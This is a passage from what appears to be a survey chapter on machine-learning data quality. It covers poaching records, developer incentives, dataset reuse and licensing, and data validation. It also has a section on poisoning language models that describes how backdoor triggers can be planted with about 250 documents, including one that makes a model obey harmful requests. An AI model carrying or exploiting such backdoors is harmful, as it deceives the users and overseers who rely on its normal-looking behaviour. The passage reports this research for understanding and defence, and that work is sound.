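The Indian poaching predictions mentioned earlier show how a cascade can grow through steps that each look reasonable, starting with the patrols. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) explains that rangers record only a small portion of poaching because they can't be everywhere, poachers hide their snares well, and the victims are animals, which can't report it.

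Suppose a team has records from two areas, one near the ranger station and one far away:

| | Near area | Remote area |
|---|---|---|
| Months with snares | 20% | 60% |
| Months with a patrol | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that a patrol finds snares that are there | 50% | 50% |
| Months with recorded poaching | 8% | 3% |

The last row is the product of the other three. Poaching is three times as common in the remote area but appears less than half as often in the file. A developer who treats months without a record as months without poaching will train a model that wrongly ranks the near area above the remote one, and the ranking will still look correct when tested on held-out records from the same file. If the rangers then patrol the near area every month and abandon the remote one, next year's file will show poaching in 10 percent of months in the near area and in no months in the remote area.

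The Indian team deployed its wildlife model without having recorded where the water sources were, which land was farmed, or whether a person in the area was a villager, a wildlife professional or a poacher. The developers told Sambasivan and colleagues that they learned only after deployment that they had needed this information.

Talking to patrollers early could have prevented much of the error. If the team has a log of patrols, it can divide the number of months with recorded poaching by the number of months with a patrol. That gives 8/80 = 10 percent for the near area and 3/10 = 30 percent for the remote one, which ranks them correctly. The correction fails for places that nobody visits, where it gives 0/0, and it is misleading if snares are harder to find in some areas.

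Researchers who tested a poaching model in Uganda and Cambodia estimated how uncertain each prediction was and accounted for it when planning patrols. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports that this increased poaching detection by an average of 30 percent. During the field tests, rangers at one site confiscated more than 1,000 snares in a month, although it is unclear from that count alone how many they would have found on their usual routes.

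### Careers, courses and deadlines

Developers in the Google study mostly consulted domain experts after a model had misbehaved, partly because of what their profession rewards. New models bring publications, citations and job offers, while employers find improvements to data hard to track and seldom reward them. The study's title, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", comes from a healthcare developer in India. Clients and funders added to the pressure by expecting "magic" from AI while being reluctant to pay for good data collection and labelling. Some developers responded by tuning their models to score well in client demonstrations.

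Education prepares developers poorly for data work. Courses tend to use small, clean practice datasets, so students learn to choose and adjust models for data that someone else has already prepared. A healthcare developer in West Africa said, "In real life, we never see clean data." A professor in the United States said computer scientists receive no training in data collection. Yet 74 percent of the practitioners had to collect data from scratch. Many admitted they were unprepared for it, and some gave up on their projects as a result.

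Start-ups also hurry to build a working prototype. This can be sensible, because a team may learn from an early model which data it needs before spending money on the wrong kind. But if the prototype impresses a client, it can become the product before anyone has checked the assumptions behind its data.

Teams usually rely on the model's score instead of such a check, but the score doesn't measure how well the dataset represents the world. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that scores also come late, after the team has paid to collect and label the data.

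Developers at large companies rely on scores in much the same way. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, interviewed ten people at Google who worked with text datasets. One model developer assumed that the data team had "fixed everything" and looked at the data only if the trained model seemed wrong. Developers who work this way miss flaws that raise the score, such as a labelling mistake that the training and test sets share.

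### The people who collect the data

The incentives of the people who collect the data also matter, because developers often don't collect it themselves. In many projects, nurses, patrollers and farmers had to record data on top of their normal work, without adequate extra pay. One community health worker in India stopped taking care to collect good data because the salary of 3,000 rupees a month was the same either way. In another Indian project, doctors ended 25 to 30 percent of the recordings in under ten minutes, which made those recordings useless for the analysis. In an American wildlife project, people often forgot to reset a GPS app, so it stored a position every hour instead of every five minutes.

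In a few projects, field workers who were unpaid or paid per task made data up. Higher pay did not always help. Elsewhere, generous payments led people to collect too many examples of some kinds, which skewed the dataset.

Health workers may also have good reasons to neglect their records. In *Drivers and Barriers to Improved Data Quality and Data-Use Practices*, a study from Addis Ababa, participants saw health workers as more focused on caring for patients than on recording that care properly, and attributed this partly to poor attitudes and a lack of awareness. But time is limited, and a healthcare developer in India told Sambasivan and colleagues that there is "a human cost" when a clinician enters data instead of attending to the patient. Improving records therefore requires giving someone time to keep them.

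### No shared idea of good data

Qian and colleagues interviewed ten data practitioners. All of them named data quality as a major challenge, but they had no agreed definition of it. One said that a person could consider a dataset very good while many others disagreed, and that there was no objective way to settle the matter.

All ten participants looked through examples in a spreadsheet to judge quality. One read the first ten "and then maybe some in the middle". If 1 percent of a dataset is bad, ten randomly chosen examples have about a 90 percent chance of including no bad ones (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The first ten rows are not a random sample, and may all come from the same source or day. Most participants also wrote their own analysis code, which let them look for whatever they already suspected. Several knew this invited confirmation bias, and they tended to assume their colleagues used more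 sophisticated tools.

The practitioners had different explanations for why better tools hadn't caught on. Tool builders thought the field was too new, while model builders thought their needs were too particular for any general tool. But the needs they described overlapped. Six of the ten wanted a summary of a dataset's main features, and four wanted to check outputs against safety limits. The one real advantage of spreadsheets was that lawyers and directors could read them too.

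The interviews lasted half an hour each, all at a single company, and tools have changed since. But Google has more specialists and better infrastructure than most start-ups, so a lack of resources can't be the whole explanation. One participant said that different teams contribute small datasets to a larger training collection: "they get added and nobody really reviews it because you can't."

### Hidden dependencies between teams

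Engineers at Google had warned about divided responsibility almost a decade earlier, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They borrowed the term "technical debt" from software engineering, where it means the future maintenance work that a team takes on by working quickly. They argued that machine learning adds its own kind of debt because a model depends on data that other people control. Standard software tools can detect when one piece of code relies on another, but few tools at the time did the same for data.

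In one example, a shop introduces new product numbers. Engineers keep both sets of numbers in the system to ease the change, and a model goes on using the old ones for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, with no reason to suspect that a model still needs them.

Correcting an input can make a model trained on the old data perform worse. Suppose a hospital's thermometers read one degree too high, and a model trained on their readings has learned to raise an alarm at 39 degrees, when the true temperature is 38. The equipment team then repairs the thermometers. A patient with a true temperature of 38.5 no longer triggers the alarm, although the readings are more accurate and nobody has changed the model. Sculley and colleagues suggest that teams keep a fixed copy of such inputs until they have tested the new version, but the copy may go out of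 date and takes effort to maintain.

The reverse problem arises when other teams start using a model's output without telling its owners. The owners then can't predict what an improvement to the model will break. A model can also influence its own future training data, as the poaching model did in the two-area example. The paper draws on engineers' experience and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Its remedies include labelling data sources, automatically checking who uses those sources, and putting researchers and engineers on the same teams.

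### When nobody owns the whole chain

The problem has since become harder to solve, according to the interview study by Gopinath and colleagues that supplied the earlier example of the missing crash records. Between April and June 2026 they spoke to 16 practitioners in nine organisations. Nine of the 16 worked on vehicles and other safety-critical AI, three on telecom networks, and the rest on industrial automation, data services and large general-purpose models. The researchers propose five mechanisms that weaken people's trust in data:

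- Teams reuse data that somebody collected for another purpose, so nobody has ever worked out what quality the new use requires.
- There is too much data to inspect, so teams check samples or let models do the checking.
- Training absorbs data into a model's behaviour, where a flaw is much harder to find than in a file.
- AI systems create new kinds of data themselves, such as generated training examples and the memory that an AI agent keeps between tasks.
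- Different teams own the sources, the processing, the models and the checks, but rarely does anyone own the whole chain.

The third mechanism matters most in systems that a single model controls from start to finish. Older self-driving software had separate parts for perception, planning and steering, and engineers could test each one. One participant described a "pixel to torque" problem in newer systems, where the cause of a car's mistake could lie anywhere between the camera image and the force on the wheels. Another said that an uneven mix of regions in the training data gave a driving model a directional bias. To find such a cause, engineers have to change the data, retrain the model and compare the results, which is slow and expensive.

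The evidence is thinner for agent memory, the fourth mechanism, because only three participants discussed it in depth. One described a coding agent that responded strangely because its memory, rather than any dataset, had become corrupted. The agent recovered after someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. No one had been responsible for looking after the memory.

Small errors accumulate when several teams share responsibility for a dataset. If five teams handle it in turn and each independently damages 2 percent of the records, each can truthfully report that it gets 98 percent right. Yet only about 90 percent of the records (0.98⁵) come through undamaged, and no team is responsible for that overall figure. A defect can also pass through several stages that all look correct. In the thermometer example, the equipment team and the model's owners each did their job properly.

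This helps explain why participants met these problems even in mature development environments. The Google interviews had pointed mainly to neglect, which a company could hope to fix with more money and better habits. Gopinath and colleagues describe organisations that already take data seriously, but where responsibility stops at each handover. They recommend making someone responsible for the evidence that links the data to the model and the model to its decisions.

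Nobody has yet shown that such an owner would help. The study included no organisation that had one for comparison, and the researchers present the five mechanisms as their interpretation, not as measured causes. They recruited partly by referral, and one person coded all the transcripts. Still, their participants worked in different industries from most of the people in the 2020 interviews but described similar failures at handovers. This confirmation is useful because the three earlier studies all came from researchers at Google.

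### What careful teams did

In the study by Sambasivan and colleagues, the teams with the fewest cascades sought feedback at every stage. They ran their models frequently, worked closely with field partners and experts, kept clear documentation and monitored incoming data. Running a model early and often gives a team more chances to notice that something is wrong, so speed in itself was not the problem.

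Small measures sometimes made a large difference. Two practitioners who collected data in a rare Nordic ocean environment wrote a plan in advance and kept detailed field notes, including the time of a lunch break. That entry later helped them diagnose a fault and save a large part of the dataset. In an Indian health project, field partners began to pay attention to data quality once they could see an indicator of it while recording.

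Such habits may not fully explain why some teams avoided cascades. The researchers note that avoiding them also depended on money, time, stable regulations and access to experts. A well-funded team can afford both good documentation and good equipment, and interviews can't separate the effects of the two.

### Experiments with rewards and training

To separate the effects of incentives and training, someone has to change one and measure what happens to the data. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) urged employers to reward people for collecting, labelling, cleaning and maintaining data. Evidence on whether this works comes mostly from outside AI development.

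*Effect of Performance-Based Nonfinancial Incentives on Data Quality in Individual Medical Records* (Taye, Gezie and colleagues, 2024) studied birth records in two districts of Ethiopia. In one district, the best-performing health workers, departments and health centres won prizes such as smartphones, computers, scholarships and certificates, at ceremonies every two months. The other had no prizes.

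| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, district with prizes | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| Completeness, comparison district | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| Agreement between records of the same birth, district with prizes | 71.6% | 89.2% |
| Agreement between records of the same birth, comparison district | 68.0% | 70.8% |

On these figures, the district with prizes gained about 13 points on the other in completeness and 15 points in agreement. After adjusting for differences between the health centres, the team estimated gains of 3.8 and 11.6 points. (The abstract describes these as multiples, but the results section gives them as percentage points.)

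The first estimate dropped sharply after adjustment, so it depends heavily on that adjustment. The districts were not chosen at random and already differed before the prizes, when 93 percent of the sampled records in one came from centres with a full set of recording tools, against 12 percent in the other. The prizes depended partly on completeness and consistency, so staff had a reason to fill in blanks and make records match, whether or not the entries were true. The researchers checked the records against each other, not against what had happened at the birth.

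A randomised trial in Malawi had less promising results. Joos, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a mHealth Data Quality Intervention to Improve Documentation*, sent text messages to 158 community health workers for a year. All of them received encouragement, and workers at half of the health facilities also received advice on data quality. The aim was to record an outcome for every pregnancy. Both groups improved, but the advice made no detectable difference. With only 30 facilities, the trial had a 54 percent chance of detecting even the large effect the team hoped for. The improvement in both groups may not be due to the encouragement, because the wider project had introduced other incentives shortly before.

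Specific instructions can improve annotators' accuracy more than bonus pay does. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) tested both with 307 online workers, who judged whether the entrances in 100 photographs were accessible to wheelchair users. Some workers received only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Others received specific rules about steps, ramps and handrails. Accuracy was 74.9 percent with the standard and 85.6 percent with the rules, a reduction in errors of more than two fifths. Workers given the rules took about 0.4 seconds longer per image. A £3 bonus for accurate work, on top of £4.50 in basic pay, raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

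The experiment probably overstates the benefit because one of the researchers had set the correct answers by following the same rules. Under those rules, a ramp without a handrail is not accessible. A worker given the general standard might reasonably decide that a gentle ramp needs no handrail, and would be marked wrong. The result is good evidence that specific rules lead people to apply a definition consistently, but instructions to annotators cannot settle whether the definition suits wheelchair users.

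*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest test of training for developers. In this field experiment, about 400 engineers, most of them on a university machine-learning course, built models to predict people's mathematics scores from job-application details. One group received training data without selection problems. The other three received data from an unrepresentative selection of people. Of these three, one got no help, one got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for the selection.

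Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias, but most didn't follow it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. A full course with practice on messy data might work better than a single handout, but the result is evidence against the idea that developers will fix flawed data once they are told how.

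### Changing what the profession rewards

Academic conferences can change incentives for many developers at once. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, opened a track for papers about datasets and benchmarks, which gave researchers a prestigious place to publish data work. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 dataset papers from the track's first three years with papers in journals devoted to data. About 65 percent of the NeurIPS papers discussed limits on how far their data would generalise, against 8 percent of the journal papers. The two groups come from different fields, so the conference's policies may explain only part of the gap.

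By 2025, NeurIPS also required standardised descriptions of datasets. *Croissant Baker* (2026) found that 426 of the 497 papers accepted to the track that year had a description that a computer could retrieve and read. Of the remaining 71 papers, 69 had no public link to a dataset, so nearly every paper with a public dataset complied.

Requirements like these clearly change what researchers write down. It is less clear that they improve the data, because they still mainly concern descriptive information, as *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) points out. A description of the poaching records could give the correct source, date and format of every file without telling readers that most attacks were missing, unless someone who knew the patrols had thought to say so.

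## Reused data, unknown origins and tampering

Many developers train their models on data that strangers collected years ago for another purpose. Unlike a team that works with patrollers on poaching records, they have nobody to ask what the data leaves out.

They have good reasons to do this. Building a dataset from scratch is tedious, as *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) notes, and only a few institutions have large numbers of medical records or driving logs. Researchers who use the same dataset can also compare their models directly. In learning analytics, which studies data from education, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that 116 of the 172 open datasets in its sample of papers had already appeared elsewhere. Developers of large language models need far more text than anyone could commission, so they copy much of it from the public web.

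Reuse separates the data from the people who understand them. The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, for example, holds health records from a Native American community. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that programmers have used it thousands of times as a practice task, although taking part in the research had not significantly reduced obesity or diabetes in the community. Agreeing to take part in health research does not mean agreeing to this second use. Some patients in the file have a blood pressure of zero, which must mean that the measurement is missing, but a program will treat the zero as a real value.

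Web data may not have a fixed version. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so two teams that download the same dataset a year apart can get different pictures.

### A few datasets for many purposes

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how machine-learning researchers reuse datasets. They used a public catalogue, Papers With Code, to study 133 research tasks, such as recognising faces or translating text. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it is the average difference in use between two datasets, divided by twice the average use. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one.

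Suppose a field has four datasets, which researchers have used 60, 25, 10 and 5 times. The six possible pairs differ by 35, 50, 55, 15, 20 and 5 uses, or 30 on average. The Gini coefficient is this average difference divided by twice the average number of uses per dataset, which is 25, so it equals 30/50 = 0.6. The median across real tasks was also 0.6 by 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each field, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015.

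Many popular datasets were made for other tasks. In the median field, researchers used such borrowed datasets 57.8 percent of the time. The equivalent figure was 71.9 percent in computer vision and 27.4 percent in language processing. Only 7.5 percent of papers on generating images tested their models on datasets made for that purpose. A lack of purpose-built data does not fully explain the borrowing, since 62.5 percent of datasets in the median field were made for the task at hand, but researchers used them less. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses.

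Some concentration is useful, because researchers need a common test to compare results. Borrowed data can also work well if somebody adds suitable labels. But when thousands of projects rely on one dataset, they also share its flaws, such as the labelling mistakes in ImageNet. The catalogue covers research papers, so it can't show what hospitals or banks train on.

### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

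If the creators of a popular dataset discover a serious problem, they can withdraw it, but they can't recall the copies. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced two image collections whose creators took them down in 2019 after criticism over privacy. MS-Celeb-1M held photographs of faces, and DukeMTMC held videos of people on a university campus. The team sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited them and found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020. If the sample is typical, the totals for that year were about 270 and 365.

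Most of these researchers used a derivative, meaning an edited copy, a version with new labels or a model trained on the images. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The dataset's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but just three of the repositories repeated that restriction. The original licence had disappeared along with the dataset's website. Five derivatives were cleaned-up versions with many images removed, and Peng and colleagues point out that this could reduce the share of some groups of people.

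These withdrawals were about privacy, but a correction would face the same obstacle. If a hospital discovered that one type of melanoma was filed under "no cancer" in its published photographs, it could fix its own copy. Developers who had already downloaded the photographs or a model trained on them might never hear about the correction.

Deleting a flawed dataset entirely isn't always best, because researchers may need it to check earlier results or study its bias. A well-known set of Boston house prices remains public for this reason, though *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* lists it as unsuitable for other uses.

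### Missing and wrong licences

A licence is one of the simplest facts to record about a dataset, so it gives a rough idea of how well information survives copying. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, checked 1,858 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models. The team searched for the terms that each dataset's creators had set and compared them with the terms listed on three popular websites:

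| Website | No licence listed | Terms listed as looser than they were |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers With Code | 70% | 16% |

After the search, only 30 percent of the datasets had no known licence, so many of the others had licences that the website had not listed. Hugging Face also listed some licences incorrectly. Creators had restricted 432 of the datasets to non-commercial or academic use, but Hugging Face listed 122 of these as open to commercial use, probably because contributors copied the licence for the accompanying software, whose terms often differ from those of the data. The last column includes restricted datasets for which a site listed no licence.

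The audit covered only popular fine-tuning data, and it counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which some lawyers might dispute. Licensing also seemed to be improving. In most years before 2022, at least half of the datasets released had no licence, compared with 12 percent in 2023.

The original sources of the text were harder to recover. Developers often merge existing datasets into larger collections and cite only the most recent one, so volunteers had to look through about 500 academic papers to find out where the text had come from. Without that history, a developer can't tell whether two collections contain the same examples, and may train on one and test on the other. The legal uncertainty can also hold up work. One person who builds large models told Gopinath and colleagues of "the impossibility of knowing what is legal data and what's illegal data". (A later section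 covers the legal duties.)

### What documentation records

The best-known remedy is a datasheet, a document that accompanies a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). It records why the dataset was created, what it contains, how the data were collected and processed, which uses it suits, how it is distributed and who maintains it. A good datasheet for mole photographs would list the clinics and cameras, the number of patients with each skin type and the method of diagnosis. It would also include a warning against using the photographs to train a model for pictures taken at home.

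People have to read datasheets one at a time, which is impractical for a model trained on hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues therefore built a tool that stores licences, sources, languages and creators in a form that computers can search and combine. A developer can use it to list every non-commercial source in a collection or to summarise the whole collection automatically.

People provide more of this information when someone requires it. Nearly every 2025 NeurIPS dataset paper with public data had a machine-readable description, but Mahari and colleagues found that thorough documentation of every source in a collection was rare. Even a complete datasheet may be hard to find. Peng and colleagues note that citations often don't lead to a dataset's documentation, which can disappear when a website closes.

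There is little evidence that documentation makes models safer. These audits counted forms and licences, but did not compare the mistakes of models built with and without them. A direct test would give two groups of developers the same flawed data, provide only one group with a datasheet, and compare how their models perform on real cases. In the experiment described earlier, most engineers did not follow a guide to correcting their data, which suggests that the datasheet would help only if developers acted on it.

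### Why a tiny percentage can be enough

Documentation also does little to stop people who hide what they have done. Data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, is a particular concern for language models because anyone can publish text on the web. Researchers used to measure the threat by the percentage of training text an attacker needed to control. If that were 0.1 percent for every model, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

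In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities showed that this reasoning can fail. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger here was a phrase that made the model produce gibberish. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

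The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table compares this result with the old assumption, measuring text in tokens (words or parts of words). The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents that sufficed | Their share of the text |
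|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |

The number stayed much the same in other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests when they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

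A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so nearly all the examples that contain it are poisoned, even though poisoned documents may be a tiny share of the whole. The clinic in the earlier example, which recorded all its diseased patients as healthy, had a similar effect despite its tiny share of the labels.

Percentages do matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative loss of quality was roughly

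Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where C and a depended on the model and on how long it had trained. If a were 1, cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would also cut the damage to a tenth. Dilution therefore protects a model against broad damage, but it may offer little protection against a specific behaviour that clean text never touches on.

### How far the result reaches

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and it's less dangerous than leaking private files, for example. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a behaviour as complex as that in a leading model, which would also be much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive all the later training stages that turn a raw language model into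 an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether adding comments to public discussions could make models favour one name over another. In the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1 percent of the tokens raised the rate at which it preferred the promoted name from 55.3 to 73.9 percent. About 40 percent of this effect remained after the model had learned to follow instructions, compared with less than 15 percent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

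*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studied models that carry out tasks as agents. In one run, a hidden behaviour almost never appeared straight after the first stage of training but appeared much more often after fine-tuning. A developer who tested the model only after the first stage would have missed it. Each setting had only one run, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Clean data also seems to matter more than the simple rule suggests. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer "Michael" in German and other prompts normally. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the effect once batches (the groups of examples a model processes before each adjustment) contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect persisted at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. In a training set of fixed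 size, increasing the poisoned share first strengthened the effect and then weakened it. The number of poisoned examples thus remains a better guide than their percentage, but no number, including 250, is a universal threshold.

### Medical misinformation

False medical text can do harm without a secret trigger, because patients may ask about the subject anyway. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The model gave more harmful answers but still did well on common medical benchmarks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites this result as a reason not to use benchmark scores as the main sign of safety. A general examination has few questions on any one subject, so a model could be badly wrong about one vaccine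 and lose few marks.

In a collection of 100 billion tokens, 0.001 percent is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. The two results are therefore of a similar order of magnitude, although the kinds of harm are very different. A common medical topic, unlike a rare trigger phrase, also appears in many accurate documents, so clean text should offer more protection.

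*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 security studies and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise medical AI, whatever the size of the dataset. In a hypothetical attack, an insider adds 250 altered images to a dataset of one million, causing a model to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. These errors could easily be mistaken for an existing inequality in health care.

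The review's warning is plausible, but all eight of its scenarios are hypothetical, and its claim that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is an estimate. The review also applies the same rule about numbers to language models and image models, which learn in quite different ways. *Homeopathic Learning* shows that the number can vary even among language models.

### Signed sources, fixed snapshots and filters

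Some tampering can happen after a dataset is released. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that someone could poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned web images, for roughly $60. That is about 40,000 images. This is possible because the publisher controls the list of web addresses but not the pictures at those addresses, and the addresses can change owners.

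A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, can reveal such changes because in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the publisher lists a checksum for every image, developers can discard the images that no longer match, though they will also lose some harmless ones, such as photographs that a website has resized. A digital signature adds proof of who released the file.

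Neither method shows whether the contents were right in the first place. Abtahi and colleagues focus on attacks by staff with ordinary access to the data, such as radiology technicians. If a technician altered a scan before the hospital signed the file, the signature would still be valid.

Developers can also save a fixed snapshot of their data so that they can later investigate a fault using exactly the text the model was trained on. But a snapshot preserves whatever was online at the time. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens. Even if an editor removed a false claim within minutes, a snapshot taken before then would keep it. Snapshots also keep personal records that people later ask to have deleted. Developers can remove a record from the file, but as a participant explained to Gopinath and colleagues, this doesn't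 remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

Filters flag suspicious content, whatever its source, and even an imperfect one can stop an attack. In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, a filter that caught 60 percent of the 250 poisoned documents would have left only 100, too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expects the filter can add more documents. False alarms are also a problem. If the 260 billion tokens came from 260 million documents, a filter that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the clean ones would flag 260,000, or about a thousand for each poisoned one. Human spot checks would do no better, because a random sample of 10,000 documents would have less than a 1 percent chance of including any of the 250.

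Some poisoned data may not look suspicious. Souly and colleagues describe research in which a model learned a response to a particular prompt although neither appeared in its training text, so a filter that searched for them would find nothing.

Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the answers of several models from different vendors or dates and having doctors review the disagreements. They say nobody has yet validated this in practice. The comparison would miss poison that all the models had learned from the same public source. Some training methods can guarantee that a limited number of altered examples won't change a given prediction, as the next sections explain.

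### Models trained on the output of models

The web now contains a lot of text written by language models, and developers who copy it may train new models on the output of old ones, even if nobody intends any harm. One participant in the interviews by Gopinath and colleagues called such text "silver data" at best and worried about "an infinite loop of models training on their own data".

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, which can happen when each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before. Rare content disappears first, and later output becomes narrow or nonsensical.

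Rare content can disappear by chance when a model is trained on another model's output. Suppose a model writes 1,000 descriptions of moles, each with a 0.2 percent chance of being about a certain rare melanoma. The expected number is two, but the chance of getting none is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5 percent. A new model trained only on those descriptions would then have no examples of the melanoma to learn from, and no later generation could recover it. If the 1,000 descriptions included only one of the melanoma, the next generation's chance of losing it would rise to about 37 percent.

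Small errors in common content build up too. Suppose each model learns the average width of a mole from T examples, whose widths have variance σ². The first model trains on real moles, and its error has variance σ²/T. If each later model trains only on examples generated by the one before it, each generation adds a new error to the previous ones, so the variance after n generations is nσ²/T.

The result changes if developers keep the real data and all the earlier output. The newest batch then makes up only 1/n of the data, so its error has only 1/n of the effect, and the total variance is

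(σ²/T) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds about 1.65, however many generations there are:

| Generations | Error variance if each replaces the last (σ²/T = 1) | Error variance if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved a result of this kind for linear models in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, and found in experiments with text, images and molecules that keeping the real data alongside the generated data prevented collapse. Shumailov's team had itself found much less damage when it kept a tenth of the original data. Developers are also unlikely to replace all their real data in practice, since they have little reason to throw away good human writing.

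The drawback of this protection is that the training set in this calculation grows with every generation. After ten generations, only a tenth of it is real, and a team that could train on only T examples at a time would see fewer and fewer real ones. Keeping the real data also doesn't correct the mistakes already in it, and developers first have to know which data are real. Text saved before language models came into wide use is the safest choice, but it contains nothing about drugs and diseases discovered since.

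## Checking records and finding wrong labels

People can't check millions of records by hand, but software can do part of the work. Simple rules catch values that break an expected format or range, and models can pick out labels that look wrong. Both have trouble with errors that resemble correct data.

### Rules for incoming records

In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) discuss how to monitor the data that models receive at Google. They warn that input errors can cancel out the benefits of a faster or more accurate algorithm.

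Checks of this kind start with a schema, a description of what the data should look like. Software uses past records to work out each column's type, whether a value may be missing, and which values or range to expect. An engineer corrects the result. The software then tests each new batch against the schema and alerts a person to anything that doesn't fit. That person has to decide whether the data are wrong or the schema is out of date, since the code for a newly approved drug would also trigger an alert.

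The engineer's corrections matter because past records may be flawed. In the diabetes file described earlier, some patients have a blood pressure of zero, so a schema inferred from that file would permit zero. The same problem affects Amazon's tool in *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, which suggests rules based on a profile of a large dataset.

Suppose a hospital uses a model that recommends drug doses based partly on the patient's weight, and the data schema accepts adult weights from 30 to 300 kilograms. A software update then switches the scales to pounds. A 70-kilogram patient is now recorded as 154, which the schema accepts. Only patients heavier than 136 kilograms (300 pounds) trigger an alert, and staff might dismiss those few alerts as typing errors.

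A comparison of the training data with the live data would catch the change. One simple distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the share of any one category:

d(p, q) = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of training records in category i, and qᵢ is the share of live records. For the hospital, the categories could be bands of recorded weight:

| Recorded weight | Training data (kilograms) | Live data (pounds) | Difference |
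|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 60% | 0% | 60 points |
| 80 to 119 | 37% | 10% | 27 points |
| 120 or more | 3% | 90% | 87 points |

The distance is 0.87, far above any sensible limit. Choosing the limit is harder in less extreme cases. A standard significance test is a poor guide because, with a million records in each set, it would detect a change from 3.0 to 3.1 percent, which hardly matters for most models.

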